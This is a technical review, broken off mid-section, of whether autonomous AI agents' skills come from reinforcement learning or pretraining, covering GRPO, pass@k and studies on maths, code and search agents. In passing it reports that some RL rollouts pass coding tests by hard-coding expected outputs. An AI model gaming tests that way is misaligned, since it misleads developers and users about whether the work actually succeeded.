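# Do the skills of autonomous AI agents come from reinforcement learning environments or from pretraining?

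## The question and the training stages it concerns

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It receives a task, then issues commands and receives their output until it submits a result or exhausts its budget. Since 2024, developers have trained these models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Over the same period, agents have gone from finishing tasks that take a skilled person minutes to finishing tasks that take many hours.

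Researchers disagree about how these two developments are connected. Some think the training tasks create the skill, while others think the model already learned it by predicting text and RL makes it reliable. The answer affects where developers should use computing power and when they should test a model for dangerous capabilities. If a skill exists before RL starts, someone with a copy of the model may be able to bring it out with some effort.

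### What goes in and what comes out

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawn from the web, books, code and documents. At each position in this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so nobody needs to mark its predictions right or wrong. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to reduce that loss.

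Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert gives the example of Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text that mentions the governor of Florida and John McCain.

Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training that is longer than fine-tuning, shorter than pretraining, and mixes code, maths and instructions into general text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical size of 100 to 500 billion tokens and says the phase prepares the model for RL by instilling habits such as checking results and backtracking. The model is still trained on next-token prediction, but the data can include transcripts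 of earlier agents at work. In that case, the model starts RL with some of what RL produced in another model.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss is the same negative log-probability, summed over the tokens of the answer. Lambert gives dataset sizes ranging from about 10,000 examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024. For agents, the examples are whole transcripts, including the commands. Lambert says this stage mainly teaches a format. For example, when Tülu 3 405B is given the same words about 2006, it names Bush as president and adds his dates in office.

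RL trains a model on tasks, each with some way of scoring an attempt, and needs no example answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates rewards based on human preferences from verifiable rewards, which suit tasks with a correct result, such as maths and code. Verifiable rewards matter most for agents.

Developers no longer run these stages once each in a fixed order. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a survey of recipes up to June 2026, describes developers using SFT and RL to train several specialist models in areas such as code and mathematics. They then use distillation to train a single general model to match the specialists' predictions token by token. Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten of these specialist teachers. A released agent's skill may therefore come from RL done on a different model, which makes before-and-after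 comparisons harder to interpret.

### One step of reinforcement learning in a coding environment

An RL environment consists of a task, the files and tools the model can act on, and a program that scores the result. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, each coding environment is a directory that holds a written instruction, the specification of an isolated computer (the sandbox) and a test script. The model acts only through shell commands, which it uses for everything from reading files to running tests.

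Suppose a prompt asks a model to repair a calendar library that gets leap years wrong. The model writes a command to list the files, and the sandbox runs it and adds the listing to the transcript. The longer transcript is then the input for the model's next command. The model opens a file, edits a function, runs the library's tests, gets a failure, and edits again. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Rollouts in *Rufus-Air* take tens to hundreds of tool calls, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) caps its rollouts at 200 turns.

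When the model submits its repair, the scoring program runs tests that the model could not read. These include "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed before the repair and should now pass, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed before and should still pass. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) set the reward to the fraction of fail-to-pass tests passed, or to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. Under that rule, a leap-year fix that passes six of eight fail-to-pass tests earns 0.75, but it earns nothing if it also breaks the formatting of ordinary dates. *SWE-Universe* uses a pass-or-fail reward instead.

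One score means little by itself, so the trainer compares several rollouts on the same task. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-software company Cursor, describes the loop in just those terms: sample a problem, run a group of rollouts, update the weights according to the quality of the solutions. A common rule for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a rollout with reward r, in a group with mean reward m and standard deviation s, the trainer computes an advantage

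A = (r − m) / s

and shifts the weights to raise the log-probability of the tokens in that rollout in proportion to A. A negative A lowers it. If two rollouts in a group of eight pass and six fail, then m is 0.25 and s about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The trainer leaves out the sandbox's output, as *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) specifies, because the model did not write it.

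Every command in a successful rollout gets the same push, useful or not. What rescues the method is the contrast with failures on the same task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out the pressure that GRPO puts on any particular behaviour. Take a group of G rollouts with n successes, where k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures contain the behaviour. Up to a positive factor, the pressure is

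k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

which is the share of successes that contain the behaviour minus the share of failures that do. If both good repairs ran the full test suite before submitting and only two of the six bad ones did, the difference is 1 − 1/3, and the habit becomes more common. Over long tasks the contrast gets noisy. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) complains of sparse rewards and coarse credit, and adds that some rollouts pass by hard-coding an expected output while some failed ones contain perfectly good searching and repair.

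If all eight rollouts of a task pass or all eight fail, there is no contrast to learn from, so developers discard the task. *CodeMidas* (2026) keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts. *Rufus-Air* drops tasks that the current model solves reliably or never solves, which leaves about 4,000.

With pass-or-fail rewards, RL training usually uses only tasks that the starting model can sometimes do, so a finding that RL improves what the model could sometimes do is partly an artefact of this filtering. Partial credit allows training on some tasks the model never fully solves, because a rollout that passes three of eight tests still scores higher than one that passes two.

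### Three accounts of where the skill comes from

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the boldest case for environments. They accept that imitating human data makes a model competent at many things, but doubt that it can produce superhuman ability in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. They expect the data that agents generate by acting in environments to far exceed human data. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more through RL.

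Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes a nearer-term version in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He says the AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skills, but he is sceptical.

If this account is right, agents should gain skills quickly where developers can build environments and slowly where they cannot, and RL should let agents reliably do some tasks that the base model fails however often it tries. Patel's example of computer use seems to fit. Progress there has lagged behind coding, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website. He blames this partly on the labour of building replica websites where thousands of agents can practise. But he also mentions that models get far less good visual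 data in pretraining, which is how someone who credits pretraining would explain the same lag.

Hardly anyone holds the pure form of this view for language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that a randomly initialised model would almost never earn a reward, so RL on language models always starts from a pretrained one. Silver's company may become an exception. It intends to scale RL with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

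The elicitation account is the view that post-training extracts and amplifies behaviours already present in the base model. Lambert argues for it in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, comparing post-training to Formula 1, where a team gets a new chassis and engine once a year and finds most of its improvement afterwards, in aerodynamics. His main argument is that RL on a few thousand mathematics problems achieved more than supervised training on as many as 14.3 million examples. A few thousand problems seem too few to teach mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the base model.

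I think this inference is weaker than it looks, because the model produces many rollouts for each problem and all their scores shape the weights. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills and says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He also counts mid-training as part of post-training, so by his definitions elicitation covers more than RL.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for a stricter version, in which the base model limits what the RL-trained model can solve by reasoning. If they are right, the base model should solve, given enough attempts, whatever its RL-trained descendant solves, and a better base model should matter more than better environments. Their experiments used single-turn answers to maths, coding and visual problems. They name the lack of multi-turn interaction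 with an environment as one possible cause of the limit they found, so the question remains open for agents.

The remaining account is that RL builds new procedures out of pretrained parts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, took a model that had already learned individual string transformations and trained it by RL on tasks that combined them. The model could then solve combinations it had not seen in training, including longer chains than any it had trained on. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar reuse of subtasks in an arithmetic puzzle. On this account, RL adds new procedures only if the model already has the parts and the training tasks require it to combine them.

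Two results seem to count against it. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had become good at two mathematical skills separately through RL mostly failed on problems that needed both. *OMEGA* deliberately left out training problems that combined the skills, which weakens this evidence, and the blog version of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports the same failure under the same conditions.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile. Although its RL tasks were chains of three to five sub-problems, RL brought no improvement unless the earlier SFT had included some two-part chains. In that setting, RL extended an existing ability to compose but did not create one. Part of the dispute is whether a pretrained language model already has such an ability from the multi-step work in its training text.

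### Counting attempts

Each account makes a claim about what the model could do before RL, and a single attempt per problem is a poor guide to that. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice p is unknown. An experimenter who makes n attempts, of which c succeed, can use the estimate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n include no success.

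Raising k separates problems a model is unlikely to solve from those it practically cannot. A problem with p at 1% has a pass@100 of 63%, whereas pass@k stays at zero for any k when p is zero. Raising k can also reverse the ranking of two models' average scores. A model with a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt scores 1% at k = 1 and 63% at k = 100, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at both.

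Sharpening means that RL increases how often the model produces solutions it could already produce before RL. Expansion means that RL enables the model to solve problems that the starting model does not solve under any sampling budget tested. The definition has to include the budget because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct answer given an astronomically large number of attempts. Expansion is therefore always relative to a number of attempts, such as the 1,024 per problem that Abdulsalam and colleagues allowed their pretrained model.

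Elicitation means using prompting, tools or light training to bring out a competence that a model already has, so calling a skill elicited is a claim about where it came from. Sharpening by RL is one way to elicit a skill. Nobody has settled how much training still counts as light.

pass@k also counts every success, however the model reached it. In mathematics a wrong argument can land on the right number, and Yue and colleagues read through a sample of solutions by hand for that reason. Lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of unit tests, though the hard-coding described in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* sometimes does.

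### Fifty steps in a row

Take a task of 50 steps, all of which must be right, and a model that gets each step right with probability q. If the steps are independent and the model cannot undo a mistake, an attempt succeeds with probability q⁵⁰. At 80% per step that is 0.000014, or one attempt in about 70,000. At 99% per step it is about 60%. (Both rates are round numbers for illustration.)

An increase from 80% to 99% looks like a solid improvement in an existing ability on a benchmark of single steps, but like a new ability on the 50-step task. Repeated sampling would not correct this impression, because at 80% per step pass@1,024 is only about 1.5%, and an even chance of at least one success takes nearly 49,000 attempts. An experimenter with an ordinary budget would therefore record the same training run as sharpening on the steps and expansion on the task.

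RL on long tasks also needs a capable starting point. Shen and colleagues train models on chess puzzles with this kind of all-or-nothing reward, where one wrong move earns zero. On a 50-step task with such a reward and groups of 16 rollouts, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would produce a success in about one group out of 4,400, and the other groups would provide no training signal. At 95% per step, about 72% of groups would contain a success. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves that if training starts on short blocks of the task, the starting model only needs to succeed by chance on a block, an exponentially weaker condition than succeeding on the whole sequence. The 80% model would succeed on a ten-step block about one time in nine.

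Real agents break both assumptions. Their steps depend on each other. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) observes that in tool use, the output of one call determines what should happen next. Errors therefore come in clusters, which shrinks the effect. For example, a model that misunderstood one task in five and got every step of it wrong, but made no mistakes on the rest, would average 80% per step and also complete 80% of its attempts. Raising its per-step average to 99% would bring no dramatic jump in completed attempts.

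Agents can also retry failed steps. If the model catches every error and may retry a step twice, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. It then completes all 50 steps 67% of the time, more often than the model that succeeds at 99% of steps but cannot retry. This gain depends heavily on how many errors the model catches. With unlimited retries, a model that catches half its errors succeeds at 89% of steps and finishes about one attempt in 360, while one that catches nine in ten finishes 29% of attempts.

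Recovery is thus a distinct skill that matters greatly on long tasks, and some developers train for it directly. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on tool use with an objective that emphasises recovery from tool errors. There is some evidence that lapses of this size separate failure from success in practice. Mehta and colleagues, who work for Surge AI, a seller of training data, report that most of their starting model's failures on one coding benchmark were near-misses. After RL, they report, the model avoided the lapses behind them, such as dropping a requirement or breaking behaviour that should have stayed intact.

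Near-misses are the favourable case, because a model may instead fail the same step every time. If it always gets the other 49 steps right, its average is 98% per step, close to that of the model that completes the task 60% of the time, but it fails the task on every attempt, at any k and with any number of retries.

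## Repeated sampling on maths and code

Yue and colleagues tested the elicitation account in April 2025 by comparing models' pass@k before and after RL, for k up to 1,024. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Where the curves cross

The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. Each had a counterpart that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school word problems and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. Two more RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were known for strong results on AIME 2024, the 30 problems of a hard US school competition. Each base model and its RL counterpart received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6. A temperature below 1 makes a model pick probable tokens more often than its own probabilities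 imply.

With one attempt per problem, the RL models were ahead, by nearly 30% for the two AIME specialists. But the base models improved faster as attempts increased, and caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 competition problems. On 821 held-out problems from the same source, GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Continuing training from step 150 to step 450 raised pass@1 to 28.3% and lowered pass@256 to 63.9%.

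The paper's summary, that base models consistently overtake RL models at large k, is a little stronger than these numbers support. Three of the six algorithms scored above the base model at k = 256 on the held-out problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six did, with 96.4% to 97.4% against the base model's 96.2%. The margins are six problems at most, so I would call it a tie. A tie still supports the elicitation account, because the same training more than doubled pass@1 on MATH500, from 34.5% to about 75%. The evidence that RL narrows what a model can solve is weaker, and depends on how long the training runs.

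The lists of solved problems fit this reading. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one range of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

The curves for code, where a model is unlikely to succeed by luck, looked much like those for mathematics. But neither starting model for code was a base model. One had already been instruction-tuned, and the other, the starting point for DeepCoder-14B, had been trained to imitate transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. The coding comparison therefore shows that a further round of RL added little coverage, but not that pretraining supplied the skill.

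A model can gain coverage by imitating a stronger model's transcripts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1 in this way, had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. The small models therefore had room to improve, and pass@k could detect improvement.

### Whether the RL model's solutions were already probable

Solving the same problems does not prove that the two models solve them the same way. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how probable the RL model's solutions were under the base model, using perplexity. For a solution of T tokens, perplexity is

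exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens))

and a low value means that the model finds the text easy to predict. They took two AIME 2024 problems and generated 16 solutions to each with the base model and 16 with the RL model. The base model gave the RL solutions perplexities in the lower part of the range of its own solutions. They conclude that RL had introduced no new reasoning paths.

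Two problems are very few to support that conclusion. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide large drops in probability on a few of them. If three tokens in a 1,000-token solution each drop from near certainty to a probability of one in a thousand, perplexity rises by about 2%, but the base model is a billion times less likely to write that solution.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with its RL-trained version token by token. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they ran both models side by side on the same text. Where both ranked the same next token as most likely, the base model sampled the token as usual. Where the top-ranked tokens differed, they inserted the RL model's choice. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but this hybrid scored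 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from RL (interval 77% to 109%).

Some of that gain has little to do with mathematics. Every hybrid solution began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to start with that word was enough on its own to raise its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. The later insertions contributed more, and they had to come from the RL model. Inserting the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%.

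This result complicates both sides of the dispute. The base model wrote 96% of each solution, which fits the elicitation account. But the hybrid's solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248, so the other 4% is about 250 tokens per solution that were not the base model's first choice. The comparison covers only each model's first choice, so it doesn't show how often the base model would have picked those tokens anyway.

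The same experiment supports the idea that RL reduces coverage somewhat. At k = 256, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. At k = 16, though, the RL model solved 40% and the base model 30%, so RL had not narrowed coverage at small budgets.

### RL-like scores from sampling alone

If RL only sharpens what the base model already produces, it should be possible to do the same sharpening without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with power sampling, which draws replies in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a whole reply x. With α = 4, a reply that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method assumes that a model's more probable replies are more often correct.

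Low temperature also raises probabilities to an exponent, but it does so one token at a time, without accounting for the possible continuations. Suppose one reply starts with token a and has probability 0.4, while three replies start with token b and have probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low temperature weights a by 0.4² and b by 0.6², so it starts with b 69% of the time. Power sampling weights a by 0.4² and b by 3 × 0.2², so it starts with a 57% of the time, because the most probable whole reply starts with a.

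Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, since that would mean summing over every possible reply. The sampler approximates them by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The sampler accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)⁴ · q(old)] / [p(old)⁴ · q(new)]), where q is the probability of a rewrite producing that version. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
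4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block and the process repeats.

No program checks the answer at any stage. The results, in per cent of problems solved in one attempt, compare the method with GRPO training on the MATH training set:

| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
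| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. Low temperature alone recovered between half and two-thirds of that gain, so much of the apparent RL improvement comes from the choice of baseline.

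The results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, overstate power sampling's advantage over RL because the RL models had trained only on maths. RL hardly improved Phi-3.5-mini's maths score and lowered its coding score, so the largest margin in the table is mostly due to a poor training run.

The method generates about N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T the length of the reply and B the block size. That is 8.84 times as many for an average reply of 679 tokens, and would be about 78 times for a 6,000-token reply.

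Work from 2026 has reduced this computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster on similar benchmarks. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wasted computation to rewriting from positions chosen uniformly at random, because the next token is nearly certain at most of them.

The method fails on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran the same sampler with α = 4 on three base models and allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens. On MATH500 it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.6, but the RL models were still roughly 10 points ahead. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement, and with Qwen3-8B it did worse than taking the most probable token each time. The share of replies with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

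This failure may come from the sampler rather than the idea, since ten rewrites per block may be too few to approximate the target distribution well over thousands of tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that rewrote only at positions where they expected the base and RL models to differ, and it did no better. In the evidence so far, sharpening reproduces most of the effect of RL on easier problems with short answers, and little of it on hard ones.

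### Counting only sound solutions

Lucky answers could inflate these scores, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models do not guess that way, but a benchmark with so few possible answers is poorly suited to a very large k.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand the solutions to GSM8K school word problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution, and the RL model had also solved 25, 23 of them with a sound solution. For AIME 2024, they first discarded 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes guess the answer without working it out. Among the hardest of the remaining 18, the base model had sound solutions to five of the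 six problems with a clear verdict, and the RL model to four of six. In this check, the base model did not rely on lucky guesses more than the RL model did, though the numbers are tiny.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning at scale and reached a different result. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, using a metric they define called CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each solution several times.

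The paper confirms that the base model catches up with the RL model and passes it on ordinary pass@k. On the stricter count, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised it.

Wen and colleagues say in their abstract that RL improves the strict measure for all values of K, which holds for those two of the five benchmarks they tested. On MATH500 and AMC 2023 the difference was less apparent, because the base model found sound solutions within a few tries. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement. They attribute this to the mismatch between Minerva's physics problems, which have free-form answers, and a training set of maths problems with whole-number answers.

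The AIME gap is still the strongest evidence from repeated sampling against Yue and colleagues. If the judge is right, the RL-trained model soundly solved some problems that the base model did not in 1,024 attempts. The main doubt is that the judge is derived from an RL-trained reasoning model and may favour solutions written in that style. But Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand and found them reliable. The gap also remained under their strictest rule, which required every verdict on a solution to be favourable.

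Their theoretical argument supports less than their experiment does. Let a be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, b the chance that unsound reasoning does, and c the share of attempts with sound reasoning. They prove that a sound attempt receives an average GRPO advantage of

(1 − c)(a − b) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever a exceeds b, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the reward only checks the answer. But if c is zero, there is nothing to reinforce, so the theorem describes sharpening.

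### Problems the starting model never solves

Yue and colleagues may have stopped their runs too early, at 450 steps. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known attempt to train for much longer. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL expanded what models can solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes began to fall.

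Two groups outside NVIDIA describe ProRL's results differently. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that training expanded the model's abilities on letter-grid puzzles, where the base model did poorly. Wen and colleagues report that it found new patterns of reasoning, but also that its developers acknowledged a loss of coverage as measured by pass@k. Both accounts can be true, because a model can improve on a few puzzles while its average falls elsewhere. Neither gives figures, so I would not treat ProRL as strong evidence either way.

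Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment. They wrote new puzzles for Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for writing solutions. Neither the puzzles nor the language existed when the models were pretrained. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. On one family of puzzles, with 742 for training and 100 for testing, it scored 0% at pass@128.

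The model learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards because every attempt failed. Partial credit for each test passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with fewer than 0.01% of attempts producing a complete solution. Sun and colleagues then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this sudden improvement after a long plateau "grokking".

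The training setup helps explain the abruptness. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 attempts. Even at one success in 10,000 attempts, about 7% of steps would contain a success, or some 33 of the 450 steps. A lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about +3.9, so it is strongly reinforced. Each success makes the next more likely, so the success rate looks flat for a long time and then appears to rise suddenly.

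This experiment meets the definition of expansion. If the model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times in a row, which puts its average chance of success below roughly 0.02%. Partial credit was crucial, and it only works if the starting model can already write programs that pass some of the tests. The result therefore fits the view that RL builds new procedures out of pretrained parts.

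The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles first could replace the partial credit, but only when the easier puzzles resembled the target puzzles. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape transferred almost completely, while practice on treating the tape as a number did not, although the two families were about equally difficult.

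Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. After training on single features, such as a rotating box or gravity, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from near zero. *OMEGA* found much weaker transfer in mathematics. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining program modules is easier than combining strategies for a proof or calculation. The model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new idea, such as finding a starting state that makes the ball repeat its path forever.

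### What pass@k leaves out

These experiments disagree partly because pass@k depends on choices unrelated to RL, most obviously k itself. If k is small, problems that the model rarely solves look unsolvable. A large k can leave too few unsolved problems to show a gain from RL. The Qwen2.5-7B base model already solved 96.2% of MATH500 at k = 256, which left only 19 problems on which RL could have expanded what the model can solve.

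Yue and colleagues sampled both base and RL models at a temperature of 0.6 because both did well there. Base models got worse above 1.0, while RL models barely changed. But Karan and Du show how much a base model gains from low temperature alone, so sampling at 0.6 already sharpens the base model somewhat. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Reduced variety therefore explains only part of the lost coverage.

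Yue and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B solves 34.5% of MATH500 in one attempt before RL, while Karan and Du report 49.8% for the same model with plain sampling. The likely cause is a difference in prompts or in how the answers were checked, since base models given no worked examples often reply in the wrong format. The 15-point difference between these two baselines is larger than many of the effects under dispute.

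For agents, the biggest problem with pass@k is that a successful attempt only helps if someone can recognise it. Yue and colleagues say they use the metric to find the limit of a model's ability, not to measure practical usefulness. A person with a reliable checker can run 256 attempts and keep the one that works. An agent working alone has to decide which attempt to submit. It may not get a second attempt, or may have to start it from a project that the first one damaged, for example by deleting the wrong files.

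The chances of solving each problem also multiply over a long job. If a job consisted of five problems, each of which the model solves once in 256 attempts, and the agent learned only at the end whether it had succeeded, it would need about a trillion attempts at the whole job on average.

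## A search agent trained on 200 questions

Most of the repeated-sampling experiments allowed one reply per attempt, whereas an agent reads what its tools return and acts again. Yue and colleagues had suggested this difference as a possible reason for the limit they found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the repeated-sampling test on a small search agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They conclude that RL lets an agent solve questions it could not solve before, at least when one search depends on the result of another. But their numbers are small, and some are evidence against that conclusion.

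### Attempts and rounds

Their metric, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of tool use. With T = 0 the agent has no tools, so the metric is ordinary pass@k. They sampled a separate batch of attempts for each T.

The second number matters because some questions have a built-in order. Zhai and colleagues give the example of asking for the nationality of the director of Film X. The agent has to look up the film to learn the director's name, and only then can it look up the director. With T = 1 it gets one of those searches. Running it again does not help, because each attempt starts from nothing and cannot use a name that an earlier attempt found. The model has to supply the missing half from memory. If it does so with probability g, and gets the rest right with probability s, then

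PASS@(k,1) = 1 − (1 − g·s)ᵏ

which stays at zero for every k when g is zero. With T = 2 the agent can read the name in the first result, and g no longer matters.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) contains a more general version of this argument. A model without a tool can only reproduce the tool's output by guessing it token by token, and the chance of guessing correctly shrinks exponentially as the output becomes less predictable. If a tool returned a random ten-digit number, a model without the tool would need ten billion guesses on average to match it, while a model with the tool would need one call.

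So agents can gain coverage in a way that models answering maths problems in a single reply cannot. If the starting model never made the second search and RL taught it to, the trained model could answer a class of questions that the starting model would miss however many times it was sampled.

### The experiment

Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call the base model, but its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The experiment therefore cannot isolate what pretraining contributed, and neither can Yue and colleagues' coding comparison.

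The training set was 200 questions from HotPotQA, where each question needs facts from two paragraphs. Half were comparison questions, where the agent can work out both searches from the question itself. The other half were bridge questions, which have the same structure as the film example. The agent's only tool was a keyword search that returned the best match from ten paragraphs, two with the needed facts and eight distractors.

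They trained two models on these questions. The SFT model was trained to imitate one transcript per question, which they assembled from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs matter. The RL model was trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps of two questions and eight rollouts each, and received a reward of 1 when its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

The test used 100 new questions of each type, plus 100 competition maths problems without tools as a control, since neither model had trained on maths. Each model made 64 attempts per question. The table counts the questions that each model solved at least once, with up to five searches per attempt on the HotPotQA questions. Gains and losses are relative to the starting model.

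| Questions | Starting model | SFT | RL | SFT gained / lost | RL gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 5 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

According to the paper's text, SFT gained three bridge questions and lost seven. The main table lists the net change, −4, as the number gained. RL solved nine bridge questions that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that RL missed.

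Zhai and colleagues put most weight on how the gap between the models changed with the number of attempts. On bridge questions, the starting model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% to 33.5%. The two were about level at four attempts, and the RL model was four points ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse for single-turn maths, with RL ahead at first and the base model catching up. Zhai and colleagues infer that RL made the model slightly less reliable on bridge questions but increased the range of them it could solve.

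### How much a split of 5 to 1 can show

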